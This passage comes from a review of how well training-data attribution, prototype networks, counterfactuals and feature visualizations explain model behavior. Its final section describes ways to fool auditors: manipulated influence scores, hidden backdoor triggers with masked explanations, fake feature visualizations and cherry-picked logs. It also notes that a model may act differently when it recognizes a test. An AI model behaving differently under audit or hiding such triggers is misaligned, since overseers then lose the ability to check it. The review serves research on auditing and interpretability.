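A correlation says little about what kind of text a method retrieves. Sindlinger and colleagues studied this in November 2026 with pairs of language models built like GPT-2 and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair learned from all the data. For the other, they first removed the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or that supported certain facts. They kept the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because there the removed sentences had apparently made the difference. (They trained only one model of each kind, so some of these differences could be chance.)

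They then used three methods to rank about 5 million training sentences by influence and checked whether the removed sentences ranked highest. The methods were TrackStar, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its eigenvalue correction) and GradSim, which compares gradients without any Hessian. To isolate the pattern, they ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence, such as "There are few cars", than an incorrect one, such as "There are all cars".

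On average, sentences with the target property scored higher than the rest in most of the combinations tested. The top ten sentences for each question were less consistent. In the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, up to 86% of the top ten had the target pattern for "there are" followed by a word like "few". At most 51% did for questions like "Which girls ran?" and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and at most 30% did for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France, and 26% did in a model trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar did best on facts, while GradSim was the weakest throughout.

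Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might rank highly. It has no reflexive pronoun, but a model could learn from it that "his" refers back to "the boy". Sindlinger and colleagues checked what the sentences contained but did not test whether removing these particular ones would change the model, so a sentence without the pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. They cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald in which language models trained without any phrases like "a beautiful five days" still learned the pattern, apparently from related ones.

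Other results do look like mistakes. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to gradient rescaling, which limits outliers but also gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

Removing the sentences that supported a fact often didn't stop the model from getting it right. The full Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the 3,221 facts that its training data covered well, or about 660, right. The filtered model got only 261 of these wrong and about 400 right. The filter may have missed some supporting sentences, and a model can also guess a fact from related ones. The filtered model also got some facts right that the full model had missed. For example, without the sentences about Warsaw, "Warsaw"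 no longer competed with "Prague" as the answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

### Keyword search and disagreement between methods

Finding texts that state a fact doesn't require gradients. In Chang and colleagues' study, TrackStar did worse at this task than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. That result alone doesn't show that TrackStar misidentified causes, but an experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, described by Sindlinger and colleagues, is stronger evidence against gradient-based methods. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on facts it did not already know, so it very likely learned them from the texts that stated them. BM25 still found those texts better than TracIn did.

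Keyword search works well when the cause and the behavior share distinctive words. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, the top ten sentences that the keyword method BM25 found for reflexive pronouns all had the pattern, presumably because searching for words like "himself" was enough. BM25 did as well as the best gradient method on questions like "Which girls ran?" and worse on the other patterns. It also did worse on facts, partly because the researchers ranked by the difference between a correct and an incorrect sentence. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searched for "France" alone. It did much better when they ranked by the correct sentence only.

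If different methods measured the same causes, their rankings should be similar. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) from a separate model, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models on each of five tasks and used every method to score 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and task. Methods from different families mostly disagreed, and the rankings from gradients and from embeddings had almost no correlation. The pattern was similar across models.

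They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. The only pairs from different families above 65% were a word-overlap method and an embedding method. An investigator who doesn't have the compute to calculate gradients for every document therefore shouldn't assume that a similarity search will select the documents a gradient method would have chosen.

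Even influence functions and plain gradient comparison produced rankings with hardly any correlation, though each method's scores predicted well which of two documents the other ranked higher. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this as agreement on which document matters more. But their test fits a separate rule for each question, and that rule can reverse the order, so opposite rankings also count as predictable. High accuracy with near-zero correlation suggests that the two methods agreed on some questions and gave roughly opposite rankings on others.

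The families seem to detect different kinds of similarity. BM25 often matched documents because they repeated the same instructions or prompt template. Gradient and embedding methods more often grouped documents whose answers had a similar structure. For the savings assistant, a word search might return every question that mentions an emergency fund, including those with sensible answers, while a gradient method might return reckless answers on several topics. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the top-ranked documents, so their results can't show which list is closer to the cause.

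Results also depend on choices within a method. To save compute, researchers often calculate gradients for only some of a model's layers, and an earlier study had recommended the first ones. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this by adding errors to the training data of several language models, removing the 30% of examples with the worst scores and retraining. The middle layers gave better scores than the first ones. Combining the layers' scores by ranking or voting also often worked better than averaging them. A poor result on the retraining test may therefore be due more to these choices than to influence functions in general.

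### Attribution decay

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) built an image generator from which they could completely remove any training image without retraining, so they did not need estimates. The generator is an ensemble of several diffusion models, each trained separately on a different part of the data, and it averages the models' predictions at every step of generating an image. To remove a training image, they switch off every model trained on it.

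This works only if switching off those models doesn't also remove some other image. Dai and Gifford therefore train the same number of models on each image but never use the same set of models twice. Four models with two per image give six possible pairs, enough for six images. If one image was used to train models 1 and 2, switching them off leaves models 3 and 4, and every other image was used to train at least one of those. Twenty models with ten per image would be enough for 184,756 images.

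They generated an image, then removed each training image in turn and regenerated the image from the same random noise. They call the largest change from removing any single training image the counterfactual radius. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. The average radius was smaller for ensembles trained on more images, whether they compared pixels or used a model that compares what images show. They call this attribution decay.

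The same thing happened when they removed all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. When they removed everything by Jones, the ensemble generated almost the same picture.

One possible explanation is that a single image makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset. To test this, Dai and Gifford divided datasets of different sizes into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, so that each removal took out the same share of the data. The effect still shrank as the dataset grew. They also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits, nearly all with one image left out, and found a smaller effect with 1,024 training images than with 256.

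MIT's *When AI art has no author* quotes Gifford as saying that this is the first exact method for efficient deletion on a large scale. The answers are exact for the ensemble, but an ordinary model could be more sensitive to a single image, because averaging many models may smooth out what only some of them learned. The check on ordinary models went up to only 1,024 images. Switching off part of the ensemble also weakens the influence of other images, so a large change wouldn't prove that the removed image was responsible, though a small change is strong evidence that the ensemble didn't need it.

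"Unattributable" usually means that the picture changed very little. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, where two images can be identical, only 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed the same whichever training image was missing. By contrast, Dai and Gifford note that even models trained on about a billion images produce a near copy of one of them at a rate of around one in a million.

Attribution decay is a particular problem for anyone who treats the most similar training image as the source. If that image is the source, removing it should lead to a picture that most resembles some other image. Dai and Gifford counted how often the closest match stayed the same after they removed it, and divided that by how often it stayed the same after they removed a random image instead. If the match stayed the same in 60 of 100 cases in the first test and 80 of 100 in the second, they would estimate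 that 60/80, or 75%, of the attributions were false. The false attribution rate rose with the size of the training set.

### When no single example is responsible

Dai and Gifford suspect redundancy is the cause. In a large dataset, many images contain the features that matter for a given picture, so the model can learn those features without any particular image. If so, they expect the same to happen in other kinds of models, and removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute. This explanation also fits the Wikipedia model, which still got about 400 facts right after the sentences supporting them were removed.

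An attribution method can therefore be correct when it finds that no single example is responsible. If a candidate wins an election by a thousand votes, losing any one voter would not have changed the result, even though she needed their votes collectively. Likewise, deleting one question from Africa and Mani's financial dataset would probably not visibly change the assistant's advice, even though the dataset as a whole taught the assistant to give it. An attribution method that gives each question a small score describes this correctly, but someone who relied on retraining with one question removed at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

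Even if removing the retrieved data leaves the output unchanged, the training data may still have contributed to it. Dai points out that if training on people's work counts as infringement, concluding otherwise would mean that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, reports the remark and considers a developer removing all of David Hockney's work from a dataset. The model might still produce something like his painting *A Bigger Splash*, because the remaining images could include parodies of it and pictures in which it appears, which would still derive partly from Hockney's work.

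The example also shows why the choice of group matters. Grouping images by artist is convenient, but after one artist's images are removed, other people's work can still contain the style. Similarly, an investigator who removed every document from one investment forum might find that the assistant still recommends borrowing to invest, because other sites taught it the same thing. It would be better to group documents by what they teach, and attribution scores could help her do that even if no single score is reliable. Dai and Gifford say that their results don't rule out attribution to groups, and that most methods are tested by removing large amounts of data.

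Retraining once for each group still takes a lot of compute. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, instead briefly trains the finished model further to estimate what it would be like without a given group. This takes much less compute, but the result is again an estimate. For a problem as serious as the savings advice, the developer should confirm it by training several new models without the suspected group and several without an equal number of random documents. If the advice disappears only in the models trained without the suspected group, that group was a cause, even if nobody can say which document in it made the difference.

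## Do prototypes and synthesized inputs show what the model responds to?

Researchers can test many claims about a finished model without retraining it. If a bird classifier's explanation points to the bird's head, they can cover the head, run the classifier again and see how its output changes. Since 2021, researchers have used such tests to find serious faults in prototype networks.

### When the network and a person disagree about similarity

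ProtoPNet classifies a bird by matching parts of its photograph to stored parts of training photographs. People who see two matched heads will assume that the network matched them because they look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that the network scores as similar also look similar to a person, and whether patches that look similar to a person get similar scores. They found exceptions in both cases, using three ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs.

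In one experiment, they started with photographs of birds that the network classified correctly and whose heads matched a stored head. A program changed the pixels in the relevant patches very slightly to weaken the match at the head and create one at the stomach. The photographs looked the same to a person and the network still named the right species, but it now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach. In one case, the stomach's score was higher than the head's had been.

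Such noise doesn't arise by accident, so the other experiment matters more in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people hardly notice. After training, they tested the network on compressed and original versions of photographs of those species. In their examples, a stored part matched the compressed version strongly and the original much less, and the network was also less accurate on the originals. It had partly learned to recognize these species by the compression marks, but its explanations showed only parts of birds.

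The same thing could happen in a hospital if most scans of sick patients came from one machine, and it would be harder to notice because few people can tell whether two patches of a scan match. Hoffmann and colleagues don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. Training on altered images made their networks more robust but less accurate.

### Whether the highlighted part supplied the evidence

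ProtoPNet also highlights the patch that matched. But each vector in its 7 × 7 grid draws on a wider area than its own patch, because the network's layers repeatedly combine neighboring regions. In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only pixels outside the highlighted box, choosing the changes to weaken the match. If the match depended only on the box, these changes would have no effect. In one of their examples the score fell by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different part of the image.

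To fix this, they run training images through the network twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted region blanked out, and penalize differences between the two matches. They also cover random rectangles of these images. This improved all four prototype networks they tested, though the second run lengthened training by about 40%.

The problem is worse in vision transformers, a newer kind of image model in which every patch of the image can draw on every other. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five models that explain their answers by parts or prototypes. They replaced highlighted parts with a flat color, a blur or noise, and found that between 62% and 108% of the evidence for each part remained. Some of that evidence may not come from elsewhere in the picture. In one of the models, ProtoViT, the evidence for a part also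 changed by only about 10% when everything except that part was removed, so its scores may stay high whatever the part contains.

Tomczyk and colleagues also had the models process each part without the other patches. The table shows accuracy on bird photographs for four of the five models and for IsoPartFormer, the researchers' own model. The last column is the rank correlation between the evidence a model assigns to each part and the effect of removing that part.

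| Model | Whole image | Parts in isolation | Isolation, after retraining | Correlation with effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (transformer version) | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% | 0.17 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% | 0.14 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 0.11 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% | 0.34 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% | 0.94 |

A network trained only on whole pictures may do badly on isolated parts just because they are unfamiliar. The retrained figures are therefore a fairer measure of how much a design depends on the rest of the picture. By that measure, PDiscoFormer depends on it much less than the other three.

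IsoPartFormer computes the evidence for each part from that part's pixels alone. It combines information from two parts only in a separate term, which the explanation assigns to the pair. The prediction is the sum of all these terms. This restriction lowers accuracy on birds by 0.7 percentage points. However, the restriction ensures only that the evidence comes from the right place. If the model responds to compression marks on a wing, the explanation will still show a wing, because the marks are inside it.

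A prototype can also mean different things in different pictures. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes a consistency score for measuring this. Tomczyk and colleagues report a consistency of 2.5 for ProtoPNet and 67.8 for IsoPartFormer. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses feedback from users to split inconsistent prototypes. In a set of artificial birds, it split one prototype into two, one for a red wing with a leg and one for a leg alone.

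### One unit, three meanings

An investigator who looks for the real texts that most activate a unit can find only texts in her collection. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several collections for the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's last layer. The top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and the top sentences from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone who had searched only one collection would have formed a clear but probably wrong idea of what the unit does.

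To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a single unit, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. But both also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which combine all the activations with arbitrary weights. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a meaning of its own. Across the four collections, the average unit showed 2.5 different patterns.

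Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar activations to sentences on similar topics, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences at one extreme of a collection therefore tend to resemble one another, whichever direction the investigator chooses. Similarly, the northernmost houses in Spain are close together and probably look alike, as do those in Norway, but neither group shows what "north" means.

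Some patterns extend beyond one collection. Roughly a quarter of the word-and-unit pairs showed a steady trend within a single collection, with the word becoming more or less common as the unit's activation rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the illusion to units that respond to several unrelated things. If so, each collection may reveal a real part of what the unit does.

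Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) similarly checked that its top examples came from at least two parts of a varied collection. If the investigator in the savings case searches only finance forums, every unit's top texts will be about finance. She would need to include medical and legal conversations too to find out that a unit responds to reckless advice of any kind.

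### Several true counterfactuals for one decision

A counterfactual input doesn't depend on a collection in this way, but it does depend on which edit somebody chooses to show. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (Islam, Eberle and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple model that predicts a mortgage default if a borrower's credit score is 748 or lower and he is behind on his payments. For a borrower with a score of 700 who is 30 days late, the prediction would change if either his score were 749 or he were up to date.

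The lender could therefore blame either his credit history or his late payment. Both explanations are true, but each leaves out that the model predicts a default only when both conditions hold. Choosing the closest counterfactual doesn't solve this because, as in the earlier loan example, which one is closest depends on how one measures distance. The lender could show both counterfactuals here, but a model with hundreds of features may have too many to list.

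### Counterfactuals that no real case supports

A counterfactual can also work only because of a quirk in the model. For example, a bank's model might approve loans for people who earn more than £45,000 and also, by an accident of training, for people who earn between £31,000 and £31,200, a range with no training examples. For an applicant who earns £30,000, the closest counterfactual is an income of £31,000. But if he gets a raise to £32,000, the bank will still refuse him.

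*The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) calls such a counterfactual unjustified. A counterfactual is justified if small steps can lead from it to a training example that the model correctly puts in the same class, without the model's answer changing along the way. In the bank's case, any path from £31,000 to the approved applicants above £45,000 passes through incomes that the model rejects.

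To look for such pockets, they sampled many points around each test case and linked neighboring points into chains if the classifier gave them the same answer. They tested classifiers trained on small datasets about flowers, house prices and criminal reoffending, and on one artificial dataset. Depending on the dataset and classifier, between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby.

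These figures make the problem look more common than it is. In the flower data, 41% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals nearby, but on average these made up 0.05% of the counterfactuals around a case. In the reoffending data, they made up 27%. Laugel and colleagues then ran three search methods on only the riskiest cases, and between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals they found were justified. In the reoffending data, at least 94% were justified with every method.

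An unjustified counterfactual still reveals a true fact about the model, which is useful for finding faults. The bank would lend to someone who earns £31,100, and a developer who looks only at realistic cases might never find that out. But it doesn't help the applicant, who needs to know how the model treats incomes like the ones he might have. Laugel and colleagues concluded that no existing method was satisfactorily faithful to both the classifier and the real data.

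Changing one feature can produce an impossible patient, such as when a premenopausal woman's age is changed from 50 to 80. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that an earlier method of varying one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent patients from breast cancer records. They instead used real records that differed in at most two features. This avoids impossible patients, but when two features differ, a changed answer doesn't show which one was responsible.

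### Edits that change more than one thing

An edit may also change more than its description suggests. In the savings case, the investigator deletes a sentence to test the effect of the saver's attitude to risk, but that sentence also mentions "potentially higher returns". His interest in returns may be why the assistant discussed investments at all. She could separate the two effects with a sentence such as "I'm not willing to take risks, even for potentially higher returns."

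Such mistakes are fairly common even in careful work. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 investigated unexpected behavior in other language models by editing prompts. An LLM judge found that about a tenth of the edits changed more than one thing. Sometimes Claude had tested several factors together, and sometimes it had accidentally altered something else in a long prompt.

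### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

An investigator could ask the assistant what would have changed its answer instead of searching for it herself, but to judge the reply she would need to know the smallest change that really works. Nobody can find that change for free text. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* avoids this problem by using small tables that contain every possible case. One table has 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000. Two others, on house prices and heart disease, have four features each. The researchers ran each model on every case, so they knew exactly where its answers changed.

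They then asked seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to edit each case so that their own prediction would flip. With no further instructions, the models usually succeeded, but they changed far more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but on average its edits overshot the closest successful one by 16% of the largest possible distance for incomes, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest one in the table, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. An investigator learns almost nothing from these edits about where o3's prediction flips.

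When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models changed too little. For incomes, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The successful edits were close to minimal, but only 14.9% of attempts across all models and tables found the closest successful edit. No model exceeded 32% on any table.

The researchers ruled out the explanation that the models' predictions were too unstable to have a clear boundary, because 91.4% of the failed edits by Llama 3.3 70B also failed under all 50 rewordings of the income task. They also ruled out an inability to compare distances, because o3 always picked the closest of four candidates in a separate test. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a DeepSeek model, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer. Telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

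Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. A later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to make minimal edits to movie reviews and sentence pairs, and found that large models did better. The smallest Llama model's edits changed its own judgment of a review 3% of the time, while the largest Qwen model's edits did so 94% of the time. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

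This doesn't overturn the earlier result. The later study measures how much of the original text an edit preserves, but it can't measure how far the edit overshoots, because the closest successful edit is unknown. The task may also be easier. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would flip almost any model's prediction about a review, so a model can succeed without using information specific to itself. When the researchers had models first list the words that mattered, the explanations looked better but weren't more accurate. The edits were usually smaller and better matched the words that people had marked as important, but they didn't consistently flip the prediction more often.

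Models' ordinary explanations of their answers contain some useful information. Mayne and colleagues showed five language models another model's answer and had them predict its answer to a similar case, with and without its explanation. Across the 18 models whose answers were predicted, the explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests some self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how edits would affect behavior, and after training, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

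Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Running the model on the edit

The researchers found this contradiction by running the model on the changed case. Hoffmann, Sacha, Tomczyk and their colleagues likewise found the faults in prototypes by editing images and rerunning the networks, so they observed the change in output instead of inferring it from a resemblance.

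An example from Karvonen and colleagues shows how much a few such runs can establish. They had Gemma 3 27B explain an animation script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. The names had evidently misled the model, and finding this out required no knowledge of its activations or training data.

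By contrast, the effect of an edit is hard to predict without running it. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit and had it estimate whether the edit would change the behavior. Giving it any of three tools that interpret a model's activations did not improve its predictions.

However, the idea that any names suggesting a range mislead Gemma is still an inference from a few pairs of names. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used only the measured results to grade predictions and did not treat the written explanations as established. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a single run is not definitive evidence.

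A result can depend on the exact wording of an edit, even when the test is run repeatedly. Karvonen and colleagues had another agent redo each edit from a description of its purpose, and about a tenth of the results did not reproduce. The investigator in the savings case could likewise ask a colleague to write his own version of the message without the remark about risk. If the assistant still recommended borrowing to invest, her first result may have depended on how she worded the edit.

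## How easily can each kind of explanation be manipulated?

Having a colleague redo the investigator's edit protects her against accidents of wording, but not against someone who wants her to reach the wrong conclusion. A developer facing an auditor may want that, and it has the most control because it trains the model, holds the data and logs, and often chooses the explanation method. A company that supplies training data may want its documents to look influential, especially if the developer pays suppliers by measured contribution. It controls only its own documents, though it may also be able to query the model. The model under investigation controls only its responses, but it may respond differently when it recognizes a test.

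### Influence scores

Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, studied a developer who cheats when training the model but doesn't tamper with the training data, the test data or the influence calculation. They used linear classifiers that sorted images by features from a fixed network. For each of three datasets, they picked 50 training images at random and, for each image, searched for model weights close to the honest ones that would make it the most influential. This worked for 64% to 88% of the images, depending on the dataset, and lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. Giving the chosen image more weight in training never made it the most influential.

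The attack is possible because models with nearly the same predictions can have different influence scores. For example, a classifier with a single weight θ could answer "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θx)). Two of its training examples, both labeled "yes", have x = 1 and x = 3. The other factors in the influence formula are the same for both, so the sizes of their scores are proportional to x/(1 + e^(θx)). With θ = 0.1, this gives 0.48 and 1.28. With θ = 1, it gives 0.27 and 0.14, so the order is reversed. Both versions have the same accuracy because they answer "yes" to every positive x and "no" to every negative x.

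Yadav and colleagues used this kind of scaling to attack a procedure that reweights training data by influence to make a model fairer. The attack changed the gap between groups in the final models by up to 16%.

The developer of the savings assistant would want to hide documents, and could do so by promoting harmless ones to the top of the list. Yadav and colleagues also promoted whole sets of examples, and did best when the set was larger than the number of top places to fill. But they prove that some datasets contain an example that no linear classifier of this type can bring to the top, and they leave large models to future work.

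Making up the scores would be simpler for the developer, but for these classifiers an auditor could detect it. If the model has d features, the genuine scores for any test example are a weighted sum of the scores for at most d other test examples. Invented scores are unlikely to fit this pattern, and the auditor can check it without seeing the training data.

A data supplier has much less access. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer that pays for the 100 most influential training examples for each test example. A dishonest supplier contributes slightly altered real examples, which make up at most 3.5% of the data. It never sees the rest of the data, the weights or the scores. In one version of the attack, the supplier knows what kind of data the developer uses and how it trains its model, so the supplier can practice on imitation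 models. In the other, the supplier can only query an earlier version of the model, and it exploits the fact that attribution methods tend to rank outliers first.

With a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the supplier's share of the payments rose from 1.0% to 4.8% in the first version and to 6.3% in the second. The share rose less in a deeper image network, from 0.95% to 2.1% in the first version and 1.8% in the second. Random changes of the same size raised it to 1.25%, so part of that increase may not be due to the design of the attack. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, 20 altered passages raised the share from 0.35% to 0.92%.

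An investigator who trusted such scores might waste time on a supplier's harmless documents. A supplier that had planted harmful documents would instead want them to score low, but Wang and colleagues did not test lowering scores. The supplier might not need low scores, because data can pass on a trait while looking innocuous.

### Prototypes and top examples

A prototype network's explanations can be manipulated even though the stored cases take part in the decision. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) had full access to the data and to networks that recognize 200 species of birds. They replaced the stored bird parts with the most similar parts from photographs of cars, then adjusted the last layer. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate network, but from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. One explanation matched the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird,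 to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

These explanations are accurate in a narrow sense, because the network does compare the bird with the headlight. But a network can classify birds well using stored cases that tell a person nothing about birds. Anyone would notice a headlight, so a more practical way to deceive people is to use other species of birds. When Baniecki and Biecek took the replacements from species that the network doesn't classify, the most accurate network still reached 85.6% accuracy. A viewer who saw only small crops of feathers and beaks probably wouldn't suspect anything.

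Baniecki and Biecek also hid a trigger in networks that classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. A small mark in a corner of the picture reverses the diagnosis. In a crude version, the explanation highlights the mark and so reveals the attack. They trained the networks to give almost the same explanation with or without the mark. In the most successful case, the mark changed 91% of the diagnoses, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.1 percentage points. In another version, the explanation pointed to false evidence for the new diagnosis. The researchers expect such triggers to be easier to spot in models that decide using concepts people have named and labeled.

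A developer can also change which real examples most activate a unit. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, fine-tuned AlexNet, an early image classifier, to respond less to the top images for each unit in one layer. Other images replaced all of the original top images, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. A company that must give a regulator access to a biased model could similarly fine-tune it so that the top images look balanced between men and women while its decisions remain biased. Nanfack and colleagues report some success with this too.

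### Searches for counterfactual inputs

An auditor may use counterfactuals to check whether a bank's loan model treats groups equally. If rejected women need much larger changes than rejected men to get a loan, the model is probably unfair. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained models that pass this check but still favor one group (*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, 2021).

Slack and colleagues studied counterfactual searches, including DiCE and the method of Wachter and colleagues, that improve an input step by step and may stop at a solution that isn't the closest. A small change to the starting input can lead such a search to a different solution. Slack and colleagues trained the model so that the search finds only distant solutions from anyone's true record, but a near one from a slightly altered record. In their loan example, the alteration adds half a year to a man's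 age. An auditor who runs the search on the true records sees similar results for men and women, but the bank can make the alteration for men only and offer them much easier ways to get a loan.

The largest effect was in a model that predicts violent crime in American communities. The average distance to a low-risk prediction was 35.7 for majority-Black communities and 35.3 for others, so the model looked fair. After the alteration, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8. The alteration totaled only 0.8 standard deviations across 99 features, and the model was almost as accurate as an unmanipulated one. In the other tests, the distance fell to roughly half or less.

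An auditor wouldn't detect the deception by running the model on these counterfactuals, because each one does change the prediction. They mislead by implying that no smaller change would work. The auditor could look for smaller changes by starting the search from randomly shifted records. When Slack and colleagues tried this on the crime model, the favored group's advantage from the alteration shrank from a factor of 20 to 1.2, and the manipulated model's accuracy fell from 81% to 75%. Searching over fewer features also weakened the attack, as did using a smaller model, though with the smaller model accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

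### Optimized images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a developer can make a unit's feature visualization unrelated to what the unit normally does. They gave the example of a startup that wants to hide part of its model's behavior from a regulator.

Researchers added a small circuit to an image classifier that distinguished real photographs from the synthetic images that appear during optimization, with 99.5% accuracy. A unit could then respond to feathers in real photographs as before but to something else in synthetic images, so its visualization could show a donut or the Mona Lisa. Changing the visualizations of the whole last layer this way lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second technique, the researchers made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without any loss of accuracy.

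These techniques add parts that an auditor could find by inspecting the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoid this by changing only the weights. They fine-tune the model on the noisy, unnatural images that the optimization passes through, so that each step leads toward a picture of their choice. They also penalize changes in the model's responses to real images. In one test, they manipulated a weapon detector that they had trained to classify assault rifles as harmless. Visualizing the feature responsible should have produced a rifle, but after the manipulation it produced a penguin. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, and it recognized 98.0% of other weapons, compared with 99.3% before.

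The attack reduced accuracy by 30 to 51 percentage points in the narrowest networks that Bareeva and colleagues tested, but by only 2 to 5 in the widest. Slack and colleagues also found larger models easier to manipulate. This suggests that results from small models may understate the risk for large ones, which have more capacity to behave one way on real inputs and another way during an audit.

To detect the deception, Bareeva and colleagues recommend looking at the real images that most activate the feature. The top 100 images for the rifle feature contained no penguins. But this check works only if the auditor's collection includes rifles, and Nanfack and colleagues showed experimentally that a developer can manipulate the top real images too.

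Visualizations can be misleading even without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues found that ordinary networks process visualizations and natural images along largely different paths. They also proved that a visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

### Genuine examples, carefully chosen

A developer that can choose which examples the auditor sees doesn't need any of these techniques. Suppose the savings assistant gave reckless advice in 500 of 10,000 logged conversations. The developer could hand over 50 genuine conversations with sound advice. Checking that the records are authentic wouldn't reveal the selection, because every conversation is real. If the auditor drew 50 at random instead, the chance that none contained reckless advice would be about 8%, and with 100 it would be about 0.6%. A developer could also mislead the auditor with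 edited prompts by showing only the few that put the blame on the user.

An outsider also can't check what is missing from a dataset she isn't allowed to see. If the developer says that no document in the training data recommends borrowing to invest, she has to take its word. A developer might refuse to share the data in good faith, because of the privacy risks that Allana and colleagues describe, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reason.

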